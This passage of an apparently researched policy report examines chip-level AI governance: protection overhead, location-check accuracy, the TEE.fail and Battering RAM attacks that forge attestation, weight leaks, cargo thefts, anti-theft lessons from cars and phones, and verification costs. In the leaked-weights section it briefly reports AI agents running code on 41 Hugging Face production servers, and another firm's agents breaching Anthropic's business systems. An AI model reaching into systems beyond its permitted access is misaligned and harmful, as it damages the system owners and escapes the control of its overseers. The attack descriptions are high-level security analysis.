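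Software can remove most of this slowdown. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker, which cut the time per token on a single chip from 8.68 milliseconds to 5.63, about the same as without the protection. In a synthetic test, combining many jobs into one submission cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times. The standard versions of the serving programs did not yet include the copying fix when Asad and Grunseid ran their tests, so a customer who only switched the protection on could have seen the worst figures in the table.

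Large models need several accelerators, which exchange intermediate results over links that are also encrypted. Encryption reduced the links' bandwidth by 10–18% and made short messages about four times slower. The overall loss of speed depends on how much of the work consists of exchanging data. The chips exchange a lot of data while reading a prompt but little while writing the answer, so the percentage loss is smaller for longer answers. With eight B200s and a fixed prompt length, it fell from 14% for answers of 256 tokens to about 1% for answers of 2,048.

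Larger batches can increase the speed loss when several chips share a model. On eight chips, the loss was close to zero with up to eight simultaneous requests and rose to about 5% with 64 or more, because the chips spent a larger share of their time exchanging data. How engineers divide the model also matters. When several chips shared the part that relates a prompt's words to one another, longer prompts raised the loss from 9% to 14.5%. With another model, where each chip ran that part alone, longer prompts reduced the loss from 11% to 2%.

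To match the output of 1,000 unprotected accelerators, an operator would need about 1,031 if protection reduces throughput by 3%, about 1,180 at 15% and about 1,540 at 35%. A company with valuable model weights would probably accept a 3% loss readily, but at 35% an ordinary tenant would have good reason to go without protection.

The low figures may not apply to the customers with the most to protect. Frontier developers train across many servers, but Asad and Grunseid tested only one. With the protection on, a network card cannot copy data straight into an accelerator's memory, so traffic between servers must go through the host processors. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the resulting slowdown, or the time that attestation and start-up take. Loading weights is also slower, which matters mainly after a restart. In one test, data moved from the host to the accelerator at 3.5 gigabytes a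 second instead of 51.6.

The slowdown comes from a feature that customers want for themselves. If a regulator only needs an occasional signed reply from a chip, providing it would probably slow the chip very little. The effect of an operating license on speed is harder to judge. A guarantee processor could enforce the license by handling all of the AI chip's traffic, but Ansari found no published answer to how much that would slow the chip.

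### Location

Published figures for the accuracy of timing checks range from about 20 to 60 miles (32 to 97 km). The lowest is attributed to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research group that published *Tracking AI Chips* in September 2026. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives it as about 20 miles at best, taking the figure from the news site Tech Times. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, puts the accuracy at about 50 miles. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median of about 60 miles.

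These figures can all be right, because a best case and a median measure different things. A median error of 60 miles means half of the estimates are off by more than that.

According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a small team of data-center security experts has tried the method on NVIDIA H100 accelerators. Such a trial can prove that the chip is able to sign timed replies, but it cannot establish a single worldwide accuracy figure, because accuracy depends mostly on how close the servers are and how direct the network routes are. An error of 20 miles corresponds to only about 0.3 milliseconds in the round trip, and a small detour in the cables can add more than that. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmark servers could give good accuracy worldwide.

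Such an estimate is more useful for checking a known address than for finding a stolen rack. An error of 20 miles leaves a search area of about 3,200 square kilometers, roughly twice the size of Greater London, and an error of 60 miles leaves one nearly the size of Belgium. Voltgrid News reports that the method can't reliably distinguish nearby data centers, so the police would need something else, such as the internet provider's records, to find the building. The estimate could still show the owner which country's police to call. The method works only if the thief connects the chips to the internet and lets them respond.

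A tenant with a legal duty to keep data in a certain country or region (data residency) starts with only the operator's word that the server is in, say, Frankfurt. A timing check can test that claim well enough in most places, and it would expose an operator that had moved the work to another continent. Near a border, even its best-case accuracy may not be enough. The check also locates only the chip, so it would not detect a backup of the data kept abroad.

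An export inspector is in the best position of the three, because the inspector has a declared address and mostly needs to know whether the chip is in the wrong country. The Foundation for American Innovation expects almost perfect accuracy at the country level. That is reasonable for a data center 300 km from the nearest forbidden territory, but too optimistic for one 40 km away. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech* relays a Reuters report that NVIDIA's own software could also indicate which country a chip is in.

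The operator may try to mislead the inspector's location check, and figures from cooperative machines are weak evidence of how well the check would work then. Voltgrid News reports that an attacker with enough money and skill could fake an approved location. The check also can't identify who is using the chip, so it would miss a forbidden customer who rents it remotely.

CSET's researchers judged methods of locating chips by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. One of them told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that only timing checks and physical inspections passed, and that timing checks were more cost-effective in simulations. CSET still warns of significant shortcomings. It expects timing checks to make smuggling more expensive and to produce leads, which it recommends following up with inspections. An error of 20 or even 60 miles would often be small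 enough for these purposes.

This accuracy is therefore more useful to the regulator than to the customer. A company whose chips were stolen would learn their location much less precisely than the word "tracking" suggests, and it might not pay much for that information.

### Resistance to physical attack

Laboratory work from 2025 contradicts the claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". Vaultody, a company that safeguards digital assets, made the claim, and RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats it.

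That autumn, a team from KU Leuven and British universities published an attack called Battering RAM. With brief physical access to a server and about $50 of parts, they could read data that Intel's enclaves were supposed to keep secret and defeat attestation on AMD's processors. The attack applied to servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

TEE.fail, published in October 2025 by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, extended the problem to DDR5, the current type of memory. The attack also required physical access to the server, and the equipment cost under $1,000. The researchers obtained keys that Intel processors use to sign attestation reports, so the reports themselves could not be trusted. They could also make work on NVIDIA accelerators look protected when it was not. The affected Intel products include TDX, which both speed benchmarks relied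 on.

Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it did not plan a fix. NVIDIA pointed to the physical security of data centers as a safeguard. These answers match the limits the companies had already stated. Buyers should therefore not expect an update to restore the guarantee on servers they already own.

These findings matter little to a company that keeps its chips in its own guarded building. An outsider would have to get past the guards, and the attack doesn't help hackers on the network. The company should still worry about its own technicians, who have the access the attack requires and could easily afford the equipment.

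A tenant is in a weaker position because the operator has physical possession of the server. If the operator can forge a report, the key service will release the key that decrypts the weights as usual, and the tenant will see nothing wrong. The tenant then depends again on the operator's reputation and building security, or on separate proof that the server is in a trustworthy data center, of the kind *Proof of Cloud* offers.

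For a regulator, the low price of the attack equipment matters most. Ansari sorts attackers into commercial firms, non-state groups and states, and argues that governance hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspections do, because no chip can be completely tamper-proof. Ranking attackers by resources makes sense for attacks that need an advanced laboratory, but matters much less when the equipment costs under $1,000, since almost any operator that owns AI servers can afford that. Seals on the servers would help only if inspectors visit, because a remote verifier can't see a broken seal.

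TEE.fail threatens some governance features more than others. The attack extracted keys from the processor, but a location check relies on a key inside the accelerator, which the attack did not extract. A smuggler who repeated it still could not sign location replies for a missing H100. A rule about what software a machine may run is more vulnerable, because the regulator would need truthful reports from both the processor and the accelerator.

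Laboratory experiments also can't show how often these attacks happen in real data centers. Researchers work on their own machines, where they can repeat failed attempts and don't have to hide from guards or colleagues. An attack may be harder for a technician without those advantages, but an operator who owns the building has them too. Records of past incidents would be a poor guide to how often operators attack, because a successfully forged report passes the check and gives the tenant no reason to complain.

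## Field evidence: recorded thefts, and what anti-theft devices did for phones and cars

A forged attestation report may never be discovered, but other attacks leave evidence. Model weights appear on public websites, truck shipments go missing, and security companies publish the malicious firmware they find. These cases give a rough idea of how often customers face such threats and whether a chip feature would have helped.

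### Leaked and stolen weights

In October 2022 an intruder broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small company that sells AI writing and image tools. The weights of its image model soon circulated on file-sharing networks. If NovelAI had encrypted the weights and released the key only to attested chips, the intruder could not have used the stolen file.

Two better-known leaks came from people who had received the weights with permission. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for it. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 an unfamiliar model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said an employee of an early customer had leaked one of Mistral's older models.

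Mistral's leak involved the kind of arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic designed for. If the decryption keys had been released only after attestation, the customer could have used the model without holding a readable copy. Meta could hardly have used this protection, because the researchers who received its weights wanted to examine and retrain them on their own machines.

Some intrusions at larger developers did not reach the model weights. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered an internal OpenAI discussion forum the year before, but not the systems where the company builds its models. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source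 code or conversations. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) describes a breach in which AI agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. A safer accelerator does not protect messages and account details, because they are stored on ordinary office systems.

A rival can also copy much of what a model does without taking its weights. In *distillation*, the rival sends the model many questions through the normal service and trains its own model on the answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) covers a warning by three US agencies that six Chinese firms had done this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. None of the chip features would have helped, because the questions arrive as legitimate traffic. Distillation also makes stealing weights somewhat less worthwhile, although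 it does not produce an exact copy.

Nobody read weights out of a running accelerator in any of these cases. Encrypted storage and a well-guarded key might have protected NovelAI, and neither needs a special chip. Only Mistral clearly needed a hardware-isolated area to prevent its leak, because the untrusted party had to run the model.

### Stolen accelerators, and diverted ones

Hardware thefts are easier to document. On August 29, 2026, a truck identified as belonging to a food transport company picked up six pallets of NVIDIA hardware in Oakland, California, for delivery to Fort Worth, Texas. According to ABC News' *$11.4M shipment of Nvidia cargo stolen in California heist* (2026), investigators lost track of the truck in San Bernardino County, and police had announced no arrests by early November.

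*Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes earlier thefts. In December 2024, thieves took more than $7 million in NVIDIA chips from a California warehouse within a day of their scheduled delivery to a server maker. In July 2025, a truck carrying about $15 million in semiconductors and Apple products vanished near Reno, Nevada, and police found the empty trailer in California two weeks later. *Cargo thieves are staging car crashes to steal AI data center hardware* (TechSpot, 2026) covers thefts from trucks travelling between Silicon Valley and Southern California. In September 2026, a crew stole two trailers, one with NVIDIA branding, from a self-driving truck company and found 40,000 pounds of sand.

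None of the chip features would have prevented these thefts, because a chip in a crate has no power. A location check could have given a rough position only once the chips were running and online. Attestation could have helped an honest second-hand buyer check a chip's identity against a list of stolen units. Secure boot would have made no difference, since a stolen chip runs genuine firmware as well as any other. An operating license could have stopped the chips once it expired.

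An ordinary tracker on the cargo works better against this kind of theft. In June 2026 investigators near Chicago recovered a trailer holding about $300,000 of copper wire for data centers. TechSpot reports that the trailer contained a GPS tracker, which had kept transmitting from the truck yard where the thieves left it. A shipper can buy such a tracker without the chipmaker's cooperation.

Overhaul, a company that sells supply-chain security, has recorded more than $150 million in losses of AI equipment since it began counting. Rogelberg (2026), in *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand*, reports that Overhaul has seen such thefts rise 34% since 2024 and the value stolen rise more than 110%. The total includes other data-center equipment as well as chips. Even if all the losses had occurred in 2026, they would equal less than 0.01% of the $2.7 trillion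 that one forecast expects the world to spend on AI that year. A buyer might still care, because the analytics firm Verisk CargoNet says the disruption can cost several times the value of the stolen goods.

Smuggling is far larger than recorded theft. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Epoch did not attribute these chips to cargo theft. If an H100 costs $30,000, the entire $150 million that Overhaul counted would buy 5,000 of them, or less than 2% of Epoch's lowest estimate. In December 2025, US prosecutors described a single network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA accelerators, which also exceeds Overhaul's total. Its methods included relabeling the chips with an invented brand name. Location verification could have detected chips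 that had reached China if someone had required the chips to respond to location checks, but there was no theft victim to pay for those checks.

Some thefts may feed the same trade. David Warrick of Overhaul told Rogelberg that organized groups smuggle stolen goods to China, Russia and Iran. Olaf Groth of the University of California, Berkeley, told ABC News that hardware costing about $550,000 in the United States can sell for $1 million or more abroad. Export controls help create that price difference. To that extent, the rules that governments want chips to enforce also make the chips more attractive to thieves, and honest owners bear some of the resulting losses.

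### Altered firmware

Most of the documented firmware attacks targeted the host computer rather than the accelerator. In 2018 the security company ESET found LoJax, malware that a Russian hacking group had written into a computer's start-up firmware. The hackers had adapted it from an anti-theft program for laptops, which stores part of itself in the firmware so that it survives if a thief wipes the disk. LoJax had no valid signature, and ESET said that secure boot would have blocked it.

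A later case was closer to the data center. In December 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described iLOBleed, malware that replaced the firmware of the management controller in HP servers. This controller is a small separate computer that lets administrators operate the server remotely. The malware faked firmware updates when administrators tried to install them, and it wiped the servers' disks. HP's successor company was by then selling servers that check this firmware against a fingerprint fixed in silicon. That check would have stopped the altered firmware from starting, and attestation could have revealed it.

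Secure boot did not stop BlackLotus, malware that criminals sold for about $5,000 and ESET analyzed in March 2023. The malware included an old start-up file with a known flaw and a valid Microsoft signature. Microsoft had fixed the flaw more than a year earlier but had not yet revoked the old files. An attestation service could have detected the attack if it had rejected outdated versions.

In June 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned that attackers were exploiting a flaw in widely used management software from AMI, but it did not identify the victims. In 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese agents had planted tiny chips on Supermicro's server boards. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report, and it has never been publicly confirmed.

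None of these cases involved the accelerator's own firmware. NVIDIA's attestation of an H100 measures the accelerator and its driver, so it would not have detected iLOBleed. The recorded attacks give customers a reason to want secure boot and attestation in the server, but those features would give a chip regulator little help there.

| Case | Secure boot | Attestation, with keys released only to approved machines | Location verification |
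|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI: an intruder copied weights | No difference | Would have made the copy useless | No difference |
| LLaMA: a recipient leaked weights | No difference | Could have stopped it, but would have defeated the purpose of the release | No difference |
| Miqu: a customer's employee leaked weights | No difference | Would probably have stopped it | No difference |
| Intrusions at OpenAI and Anthropic | No difference | No difference | No difference |
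| Distillation by six Chinese firms | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| NVIDIA cargo that vanished after Oakland | No difference | Could reveal stolen chips to an honest buyer | Could give a rough position once the chips are online |
| Export scheme with relabeled accelerators | No difference | Could reveal the chips' true identity | Could have detected it if the chips had to answer |
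| LoJax | Would have stopped it | Could have detected it | No difference |
| iLOBleed | Would have stopped it, if built into the management controller | Could have detected it, if it covered that controller | No difference |
| BlackLotus | Failed | Could have detected it, if the verifier refused old versions | No difference |

### How much the record misses

A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. A company that does notice may keep quiet to protect its reputation, and an intelligence agency that stole a model would not publish it. The known cases are therefore mostly leaks in which somebody put the files online. They are poor evidence about state espionage, which RAND's highest security levels address.

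Malicious firmware is hard to count because attackers design it to stay hidden. Amnpardaz traced iLOBleed back to 2020, at least a year before it published its findings. For both weights and firmware, a short list of cases doesn't show that attacks are rare.

Stolen trucks are harder to overlook, but the figures are still incomplete. Fortune (2015) reported that police, insurers and carriers shared little information, that carriers wanted to avoid embarrassment, and that fewer than half of CargoNet's records included the value of the loss. CargoNet counted 3,594 cargo thefts of all kinds in 2025, with total losses of $725 million and an average of nearly $275,000. That average matches the total only if it covers about 2,640 of the thefts, which suggests that some values are still missing. Victims can also report thefts late. The victim of the Oakland theft went to the police on September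 13, fifteen days after the truck left.

Sources also disagree about the trend. CargoNet recorded fewer thefts in 2025 than the 3,854 it counted in 2024, but the average loss, previously about $200,000, rose. Hale (2026), in *Organized criminals are increasingly targeting data center cargo*, describes both the number of thefts and the losses as rising. Overhaul's figures come from a company that sells security, and the press is more likely to notice a theft when the goods are NVIDIA's.

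Thefts would have to be extremely under-reported to exceed smuggling. Even if thieves had taken ten times as much as Overhaul recorded, and all of it had been accelerators, the total would be about 50,000 H100s, less than a fifth of the lowest estimate for smuggling.

### Hidden trackers in cars

Nobody has yet run a field study of anti-theft features in AI chips. The closest evidence comes from cars and phones, beginning with LoJack, a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. When an owner reports a theft, the police switch the transmitter on remotely and follow its signal. Nothing on the outside of a car shows whether it has one.

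*Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) tests whether LoJack deterred car thieves by checking whether thefts fell in American cities after it arrived, compared with cities that did not yet have it. LoJack began in Massachusetts in 1986 and served 12 markets by the end of 1994. According to NBER's summary of the results, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), central cities had one fewer car theft a year for every three LoJacks installed. Police recovered 95% of stolen cars that had the device, compared with roughly 60% of all stolen cars. In Los Angeles alone, they also broke up 53 "chop shops", where criminals take stolen cars apart.

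Most of the benefit went to people who had not bought a LoJack. A rough calculation shows why. The average theft cost about $4,000 for a car without the device and $1,000 for a car with it. If a third of a theft disappears for each LoJack, each device prevents about $1,300 in losses a year across the city. The buyer saves $3,000, but only if a thief takes that particular car. If the yearly chance of that is 2%, the saving is worth

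**0.02 × $3,000 = $60 a year**

That is less than 5% of what the whole city gains. The 2% is only an illustration, but Ayres and Levitt similarly estimated that owners and their insurers together receive less than 10% of the total benefit. They also estimated that in high-crime areas an extra LoJack brought society benefits fifteen times its cost. By those figures, the buyer and insurer together would gain less than one and a half times the cost, and an insured driver much less. Drivers therefore buy too few, and the insurance discounts were much too small to correct this.

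The study's main weakness is that LoJack did not enter cities at random. The company needed permission and had reason to start where theft was worst, and theft may fall anyway in a city where it is unusually high. LoJack therefore can't be credited with all of the 50% fall in Boston's theft rate after it arrived. The estimate of one theft prevented for every three devices also comes from a period when only about 2% of cars had one, so it may not hold when many more do.

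### When thieves know which goods have trackers

In Mexico, by contrast, thieves could tell which cars to avoid. Ford put LoJack into certain new models in some states but not others, starting with a trial in 1999, and its dealers advertised it. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, compared thefts across models, states and years and found that the risk of theft fell by 48% for the protected cars. But thefts of the same models rose in states where Ford sold them without LoJack, which offset 18% of that reduction.

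The estimate of displacement is less certain than it looks. An earlier draft, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (2008), put the fall at 55% and suggested that thefts elsewhere replaced most of the prevented ones. Ford also chose which models and states to include, so they may differ from the rest in other ways. In both versions, however, a visible tracker protects its owner partly by shifting thefts to other people, while a hidden one protects everyone nearby.

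Thieves could easily find out which generation of accelerators has a location check or a lock, because data-center buyers read the specifications. If the feature were voluntary and limited to one product line, thieves might therefore switch to older chips, memory or another brand. A manufacturer that fitted it to every chip would leave them fewer alternatives.

The Mexican program also shows that some owners would pay little for the service. Ford covered the first year, after which it cost about $100 a year. Every car in the program started with the service, but only 40% of the three-year-old cars still had it. The theft risk stayed roughly as low as before, so owners who let the service lapse still benefited from those who kept paying.

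A tracker also needs somebody to act on its signal. LoJack's Mexican operator did not trust the local police enough to give them the system, but only the police could legally seize a stolen car. An American company that traces its stolen accelerators to a warehouse in another country will likewise depend on that country's police to seize them.

### Locks on engines

An engine immobilizer works without the police, because the engine doesn't start unless a small transmitter in the key sends the right code. The European Union required immobilizers in all new cars from October 1998. Jan van Ours and Ben Vollaard studied the effect in the Netherlands in *The engine immobilizer* (Economic Journal, 2016).

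They compared theft rates among cars of different models and ages between 1995 and 2008, as protected cars gradually replaced older ones. They estimated that the rule reduced the overall rate of car theft by about 40%, after allowing for thieves who switched to older cars. Each prevented theft cost about €1,500, a fraction of what a stolen car costs society. The rule covered every new model at the same time, so they had no exempt new cars for comparison, and some of the fall may reflect better door locks or other changes in newer cars.

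US law, by contrast, did not require immobilizers. In 2015 they were standard on only 26% of Hyundai and Kia models, compared with 96% of other makers' models, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute, which insurers fund. Thefts of the cars without immobilizers rose sharply after videos on social media showed how to start them. Hyundai and Kia later issued a software update that prevents the engine from starting unless the driver has unlocked the car with the key.

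In 2024 the Institute reported that insurance claims for theft of the whole vehicle were 64% lower among updated cars than among similar cars without the update. Owners who installed the update may also have taken more care of their cars, so the software probably doesn't account for the whole difference. Vandalism claims were 61% higher among the updated cars, probably because thieves broke in before they discovered that the engine would not start. Similarly, if thieves discover that a chip owner's servers won't run only after stealing them, the owner has still lost the servers and the cluster will still be late.

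### Locks on phones, and how thieves got around them

Apple introduced Activation Lock in September 2013. The feature ties an iPhone to its owner's Apple account, and Apple's servers block anyone from setting the phone up again without the account password, even after it has been erased. A thief therefore cannot easily sell the phone as a working one.

Prosecutors and police soon reported large falls in thefts of Apple products. Between the six months before the feature appeared and the six months after, iPhone robberies fell 38% in San Francisco and iPhone thefts fell 24% in London. In New York City, robberies of Apple products fell 19% from the first five months of 2013 to the same months of 2014, while robberies of Samsung phones rose more than 40%. Samsung phones didn't have a comparable lock for most of this time, so the rise suggests that some thieves switched to stealing them.

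These are police counts rather than a controlled study, so they can't separate the lock's effect from changes in policing, brand popularity or how victims reported thefts. The New York attorney general and the San Francisco district attorney, who published the figures, were also campaigning for laws to require such locks. The contrast between brands is more persuasive than any single percentage, because a general change in crime should have affected both brands.

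The early success did not last everywhere, and stolen phones kept some of their value despite the lock. Londoners reported about 80,000 stolen phones in 2024, up from about 64,000 the year before. In October 2025 the Metropolitan Police announced that it had broken up a gang it suspected of sending up to 40,000 stolen phones from Britain to China in a year. The investigation began when a victim traced an iPhone to a warehouse near Heathrow Airport, where officers found a box of almost 900 phones.

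Thieves have several ways to make money from a locked phone. They can watch the owner type the passcode before they take it, or send messages that trick the owner into removing the lock. The Financial Times reported in 2025 on a building in Shenzhen where traders buy phones stolen in Western countries and break up the locked ones for parts. Apple extended Activation Lock in 2024 to parts such as batteries, cameras and screens, so that a repair shop can't fully set up a part from a locked phone. Mobile networks also share a blacklist of stolen phones' identity numbers, but networks in some countries, including China, do not apply it, so a phone blocked in London may connect normally there.

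A thief who stole a server would have similar choices. The accelerator's own memory sits in the same package as the chip and would be hard to reuse. But the server also holds ordinary memory modules, processors and disks, which a lock on the accelerator would not affect. Rogelberg describes a memory shortage that experts fear will last for years, which makes these parts worth selling.

### Who pays for protection that benefits others

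LoJack buyers received only a small share of the benefit they created, and accelerator buyers may be in a similar position. If enough chips had a location check or a lock, stealing chips would be less profitable, which would also benefit insurers, freight companies and companies that had not paid for either feature. A buyer that considers only its own losses would therefore spend too little on protection, and the chips it left unprotected would also be of no use to a regulator.

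The problem is probably smaller for AI chips than for cars, because a few very large companies buy many of the chips. A company that owned a fifth of the accelerators thieves might target would receive roughly a fifth of the deterrence, a far larger share than any single driver gets. The rest would still go to other owners. Smaller buyers, such as neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out accelerators), would have more reason to let the large ones pay.

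Europe solved the equivalent problem for cars by requiring anti-theft devices, and Ford solved it for a time by paying for the device in every car it had chosen. Both cases weaken the idea that customer demand alone would spread a governance feature, but they support making the feature standard in every chip. Theft prevention could then be one reason for a mandate, although recorded thefts of AI equipment are too small to justify an expensive one.

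### Who holds the switch

LoJack cut the theft risk for protected Mexican cars by 48%, more than the immobilizer cut Dutch car theft overall. The studies measured different things, but their figures do not show that locks always deter thieves better than trackers. However, a tracker depends on police who will recover the goods, and chip thieves can sell abroad for about twice the American price. A lock is the stronger deterrent for goods that leave the country because it reduces what buyers abroad will pay.

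A theft that CNN reported in 2022 resembles chip theft more closely than phone theft does. Russian troops took nearly $5 million worth of farm machinery from a dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol and moved some of it to Chechnya, more than 1,000 km away. The dealer tracked the machines by GPS, and someone locked them remotely. The thieves could not start the combine harvesters, though CNN's source said they had found people to try to bypass the lock and could still sell the parts. No police force was going to recover the harvesters, so without the lock, the tracker would only have shown the dealer where they were.

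The dealer wanted the machines stopped, but a farmer who had bought one might still wonder who else could stop it, and on whose orders. Chip buyers have the same worry about remote shutdown, and NVIDIA has publicly rejected kill switches.

Remote locks on phones and cars have already been used against their owners. In 2014 a hacker used Apple's Find My iPhone service to lock people's phones in Australia and New Zealand and demand money. Apple said nobody had broken into its systems, so the hacker had probably used passwords stolen elsewhere. In 2010 a former employee of a car dealership in Austin, Texas, used a colleague's account to disable more than 100 customers' cars over the internet. The dealer had installed devices in the cars so that it could immobilize them if buyers stopped paying. The Texas devices are the closer parallel to a regulator's operating license, because someone other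 than the owner controlled them from the start.

A phone's owner can turn off Activation Lock before selling the phone, but a thief can't. Its record therefore supports a lock that the chip's owner controls, but not a license that a government could withhold from that owner. An owner-controlled lock would do nothing to stop diversion.

### Where data centers differ

Thieves take phones and cars that their owners use every day, but most of the recorded chip thefts happened in warehouses or on trucks. A company that ships a few loads worth $10 million each can afford guards, seals and a tracker on every pallet, which would be absurd for every parked car. Drivers had to spend their money on devices in their cars, but a chip company could spend some of its anti-theft money on protecting a small number of journeys instead.

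An iPhone also has to contact Apple before a new owner can set it up, but an accelerator can run for years in a private cluster with no outside connection. Petrie points out that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are shielded, disconnected and in an unknown place. A lock that works offline must therefore either be closed when the chips arrive and open only with the buyer's secret, or close by itself unless someone keeps renewing it. The buyer's secret would protect a shipment with little trouble for an honest owner. Renewal would protect the chips for longer, but every honest owner would depend on the renewal service to prevent a theft that most will never experience.

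A mistaken lock can also cause much more disruption with AI chips than with phones. A phone that locks by accident inconveniences one person, who can prove ownership and use another phone in the meantime. When thousands of accelerators train one model together, each step finishes only when the slowest of them does, so a mistaken lock on one server can stop the whole job.

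## Surveys and cost estimates: does customer demand make adoption cheaper?

A governance feature has five costs: the security base that chips already carry, extra hardening for cases where the owner may be the attacker, the servers and staff that verify chips, the speed a chip loses while a protection is on, and the risk of locking a chip by mistake. Customers already pay for the security base, so their demand makes adoption cheaper from here on only if they also pay for some of the other four.

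### The security base and the hardening

A location check can reuse the secret key, secure boot and attestation that chipmakers built for commercial customers. AI Frontiers points out that the chips already have the hardware for communication, so NVIDIA would only need to issue a firmware update. Transformer cites research suggesting that the update might cost less than $1 million, or under $1 per chip if a million chips received it. An H100 cost about $34,000 in 2022, according to Epoch AI. Without these existing features, a regulator would have to pay for new silicon and then wait for a new generation of chips.

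Hardening costs more, and the amount depends on the design. Ansari compares several ways to meter how much work a chip does. The cheapest is to adapt the H100's existing performance counters, but it is also the weakest, because those counters were designed for debugging and are accessible through firmware interfaces. Petrie's scattered off-switch circuits need new silicon, but even 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use only 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. A guarantee processor in a tamper-proof enclosure would be easier to protect physically, but a single flaw in it could defeat the whole scheme.

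Time may be a bigger obstacle than the chip hardware. Leading firms would need 18 months to four years for development, and Ansari cites an estimate that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use.

The Institute for Progress proposes a $30 million program to build a prototype that works under realistic conditions. Epoch AI counts roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by the five largest designers up to late 2025, so the program would cost $1.50 per chip. Turning the prototype into a product would cost more, but the figure suggests that money is not companies' main obstacle. The Institute for Progress says that no company in the industry has the right combination of skills, resources and incentives. Customers could supply the incentive, but most have no use for a chip secured against its own owner.

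### CSET's estimate of what verification would cost

CSET's September 2026 study compares the cost of finding diverted chips through timing checks and through physical inspections. Jacob Feldgoise, one of its three authors, described the method to Tavenner. The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios. In each one they modeled what both methods would cost and how many diverted chips each would probably detect, which gives a common measure:

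**cost-effectiveness = diverted chips detected ÷ dollars spent**

Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar in any of the scenarios.

This one-sided result makes sense. Inspection costs rise with the number of data centers because inspectors have to travel to each one, but a network of landmark servers costs about the same whether it checks 100,000 chips or a million. CSET therefore expects timing checks to scale better than inspections.

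The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, a critical commentary from November 2026, gives CSET's range for the size of that network as 39 to 500 servers. If each server cost $25,000 a year to run, a figure chosen here for illustration, the network would cost about $1 million to $12.5 million a year. That is roughly $1 to $12.50 per chip per year if the network checked a million exported chips, or $10 to $125 if it checked only 100,000.

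In 2024, IAPS had given a lower estimate of less than $1 million to set up a software-only scheme and maintain it for several years. At the price assumed above, $1 million would run 39 servers for about one year, so the earlier estimate holds only if the network is smaller or the servers are much cheaper.

Neither calculation includes the cost of staff to keep a register of where each chip should be and investigate alarms. CSET recommends making one organization responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even when the chip changes hands. This could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Using a third party would lose some of the savings from sharing, because NVIDIA already runs a verification service for its customers. Companies could choose their own method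 at first, and BIS would decide after a trial period whether to mandate one.

The cost also depends on how the chips sign their replies. Signing in ordinary software is the cheapest option and the least secure. Signing in new hardware is the most secure, but chips already in use don't have that hardware. CSET recommends signing in firmware as a compromise. The R Street Institute, citing CSET's report, notes that some chips under export controls lack the secure enclave that would hold the signing key. Those chips would need another method, perhaps inspections, which cost more.

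CSET concludes that the United States could deploy location verification at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but that the checks' shortcomings limit their net value and have received too little attention. The simulations strongly support the ranking of the two methods. They are weaker evidence that timing checks are worth their cost, because that depends on how many chips smugglers are moving and how many smugglers would give up. Feldgoise called the amount of deterrence unknowable.

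CSET's measure counts only diverted chips, so it would not reflect any benefit to buyers. That benefit is probably small. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* says that timing checks offer little visibility while chips are in transit or in warehouses, where most of the recorded thefts happened. Buyers would have little reason to pay for the servers, so either the government would have to fund them or a rule would have to require someone to pay.

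### What buyers say about confidential computing

Demand for confidential computing is much better documented. *Unlocking the Future of Data Security* (Bues, 2025) reports on a survey of 600 IT leaders that the market research firm IDC ran in July 2025. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes the technology, sponsored the survey. The respondents came from seven countries and 15 industries. All were managers or more senior and worked every week on systems that handle confidential or regulated data.

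| Industry | Respondents | In production | Piloting or testing | Planning within 24 months | No active plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial services | 100 | 37% | 58% | 3% | 2% |
| Healthcare | 100 | 29% | 64% | 5% | 2% |
| Government | 100 | 21% | 73% | 1% | 5% |
| All other industries | 300 | 8% | 48% | 34% | 10% |
| Total | 600 | 18% | 57% | 19% | 6% |

The headline figure of 75% combines organizations piloting confidential computing with those running it in production. The white paper's summary describes all of them as already using the technology, while its conclusion describes them as piloting or planning to deploy it. The Linux Foundation's *New Study Finds Confidential Computing Emerging as a Strategic Imperative* (2025), the press release for the survey, says that they are "adopting" the technology and that it is moving from niche to mainstream. Yet 78% of respondents said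 one challenge was that it is a niche technology with limited proof points.

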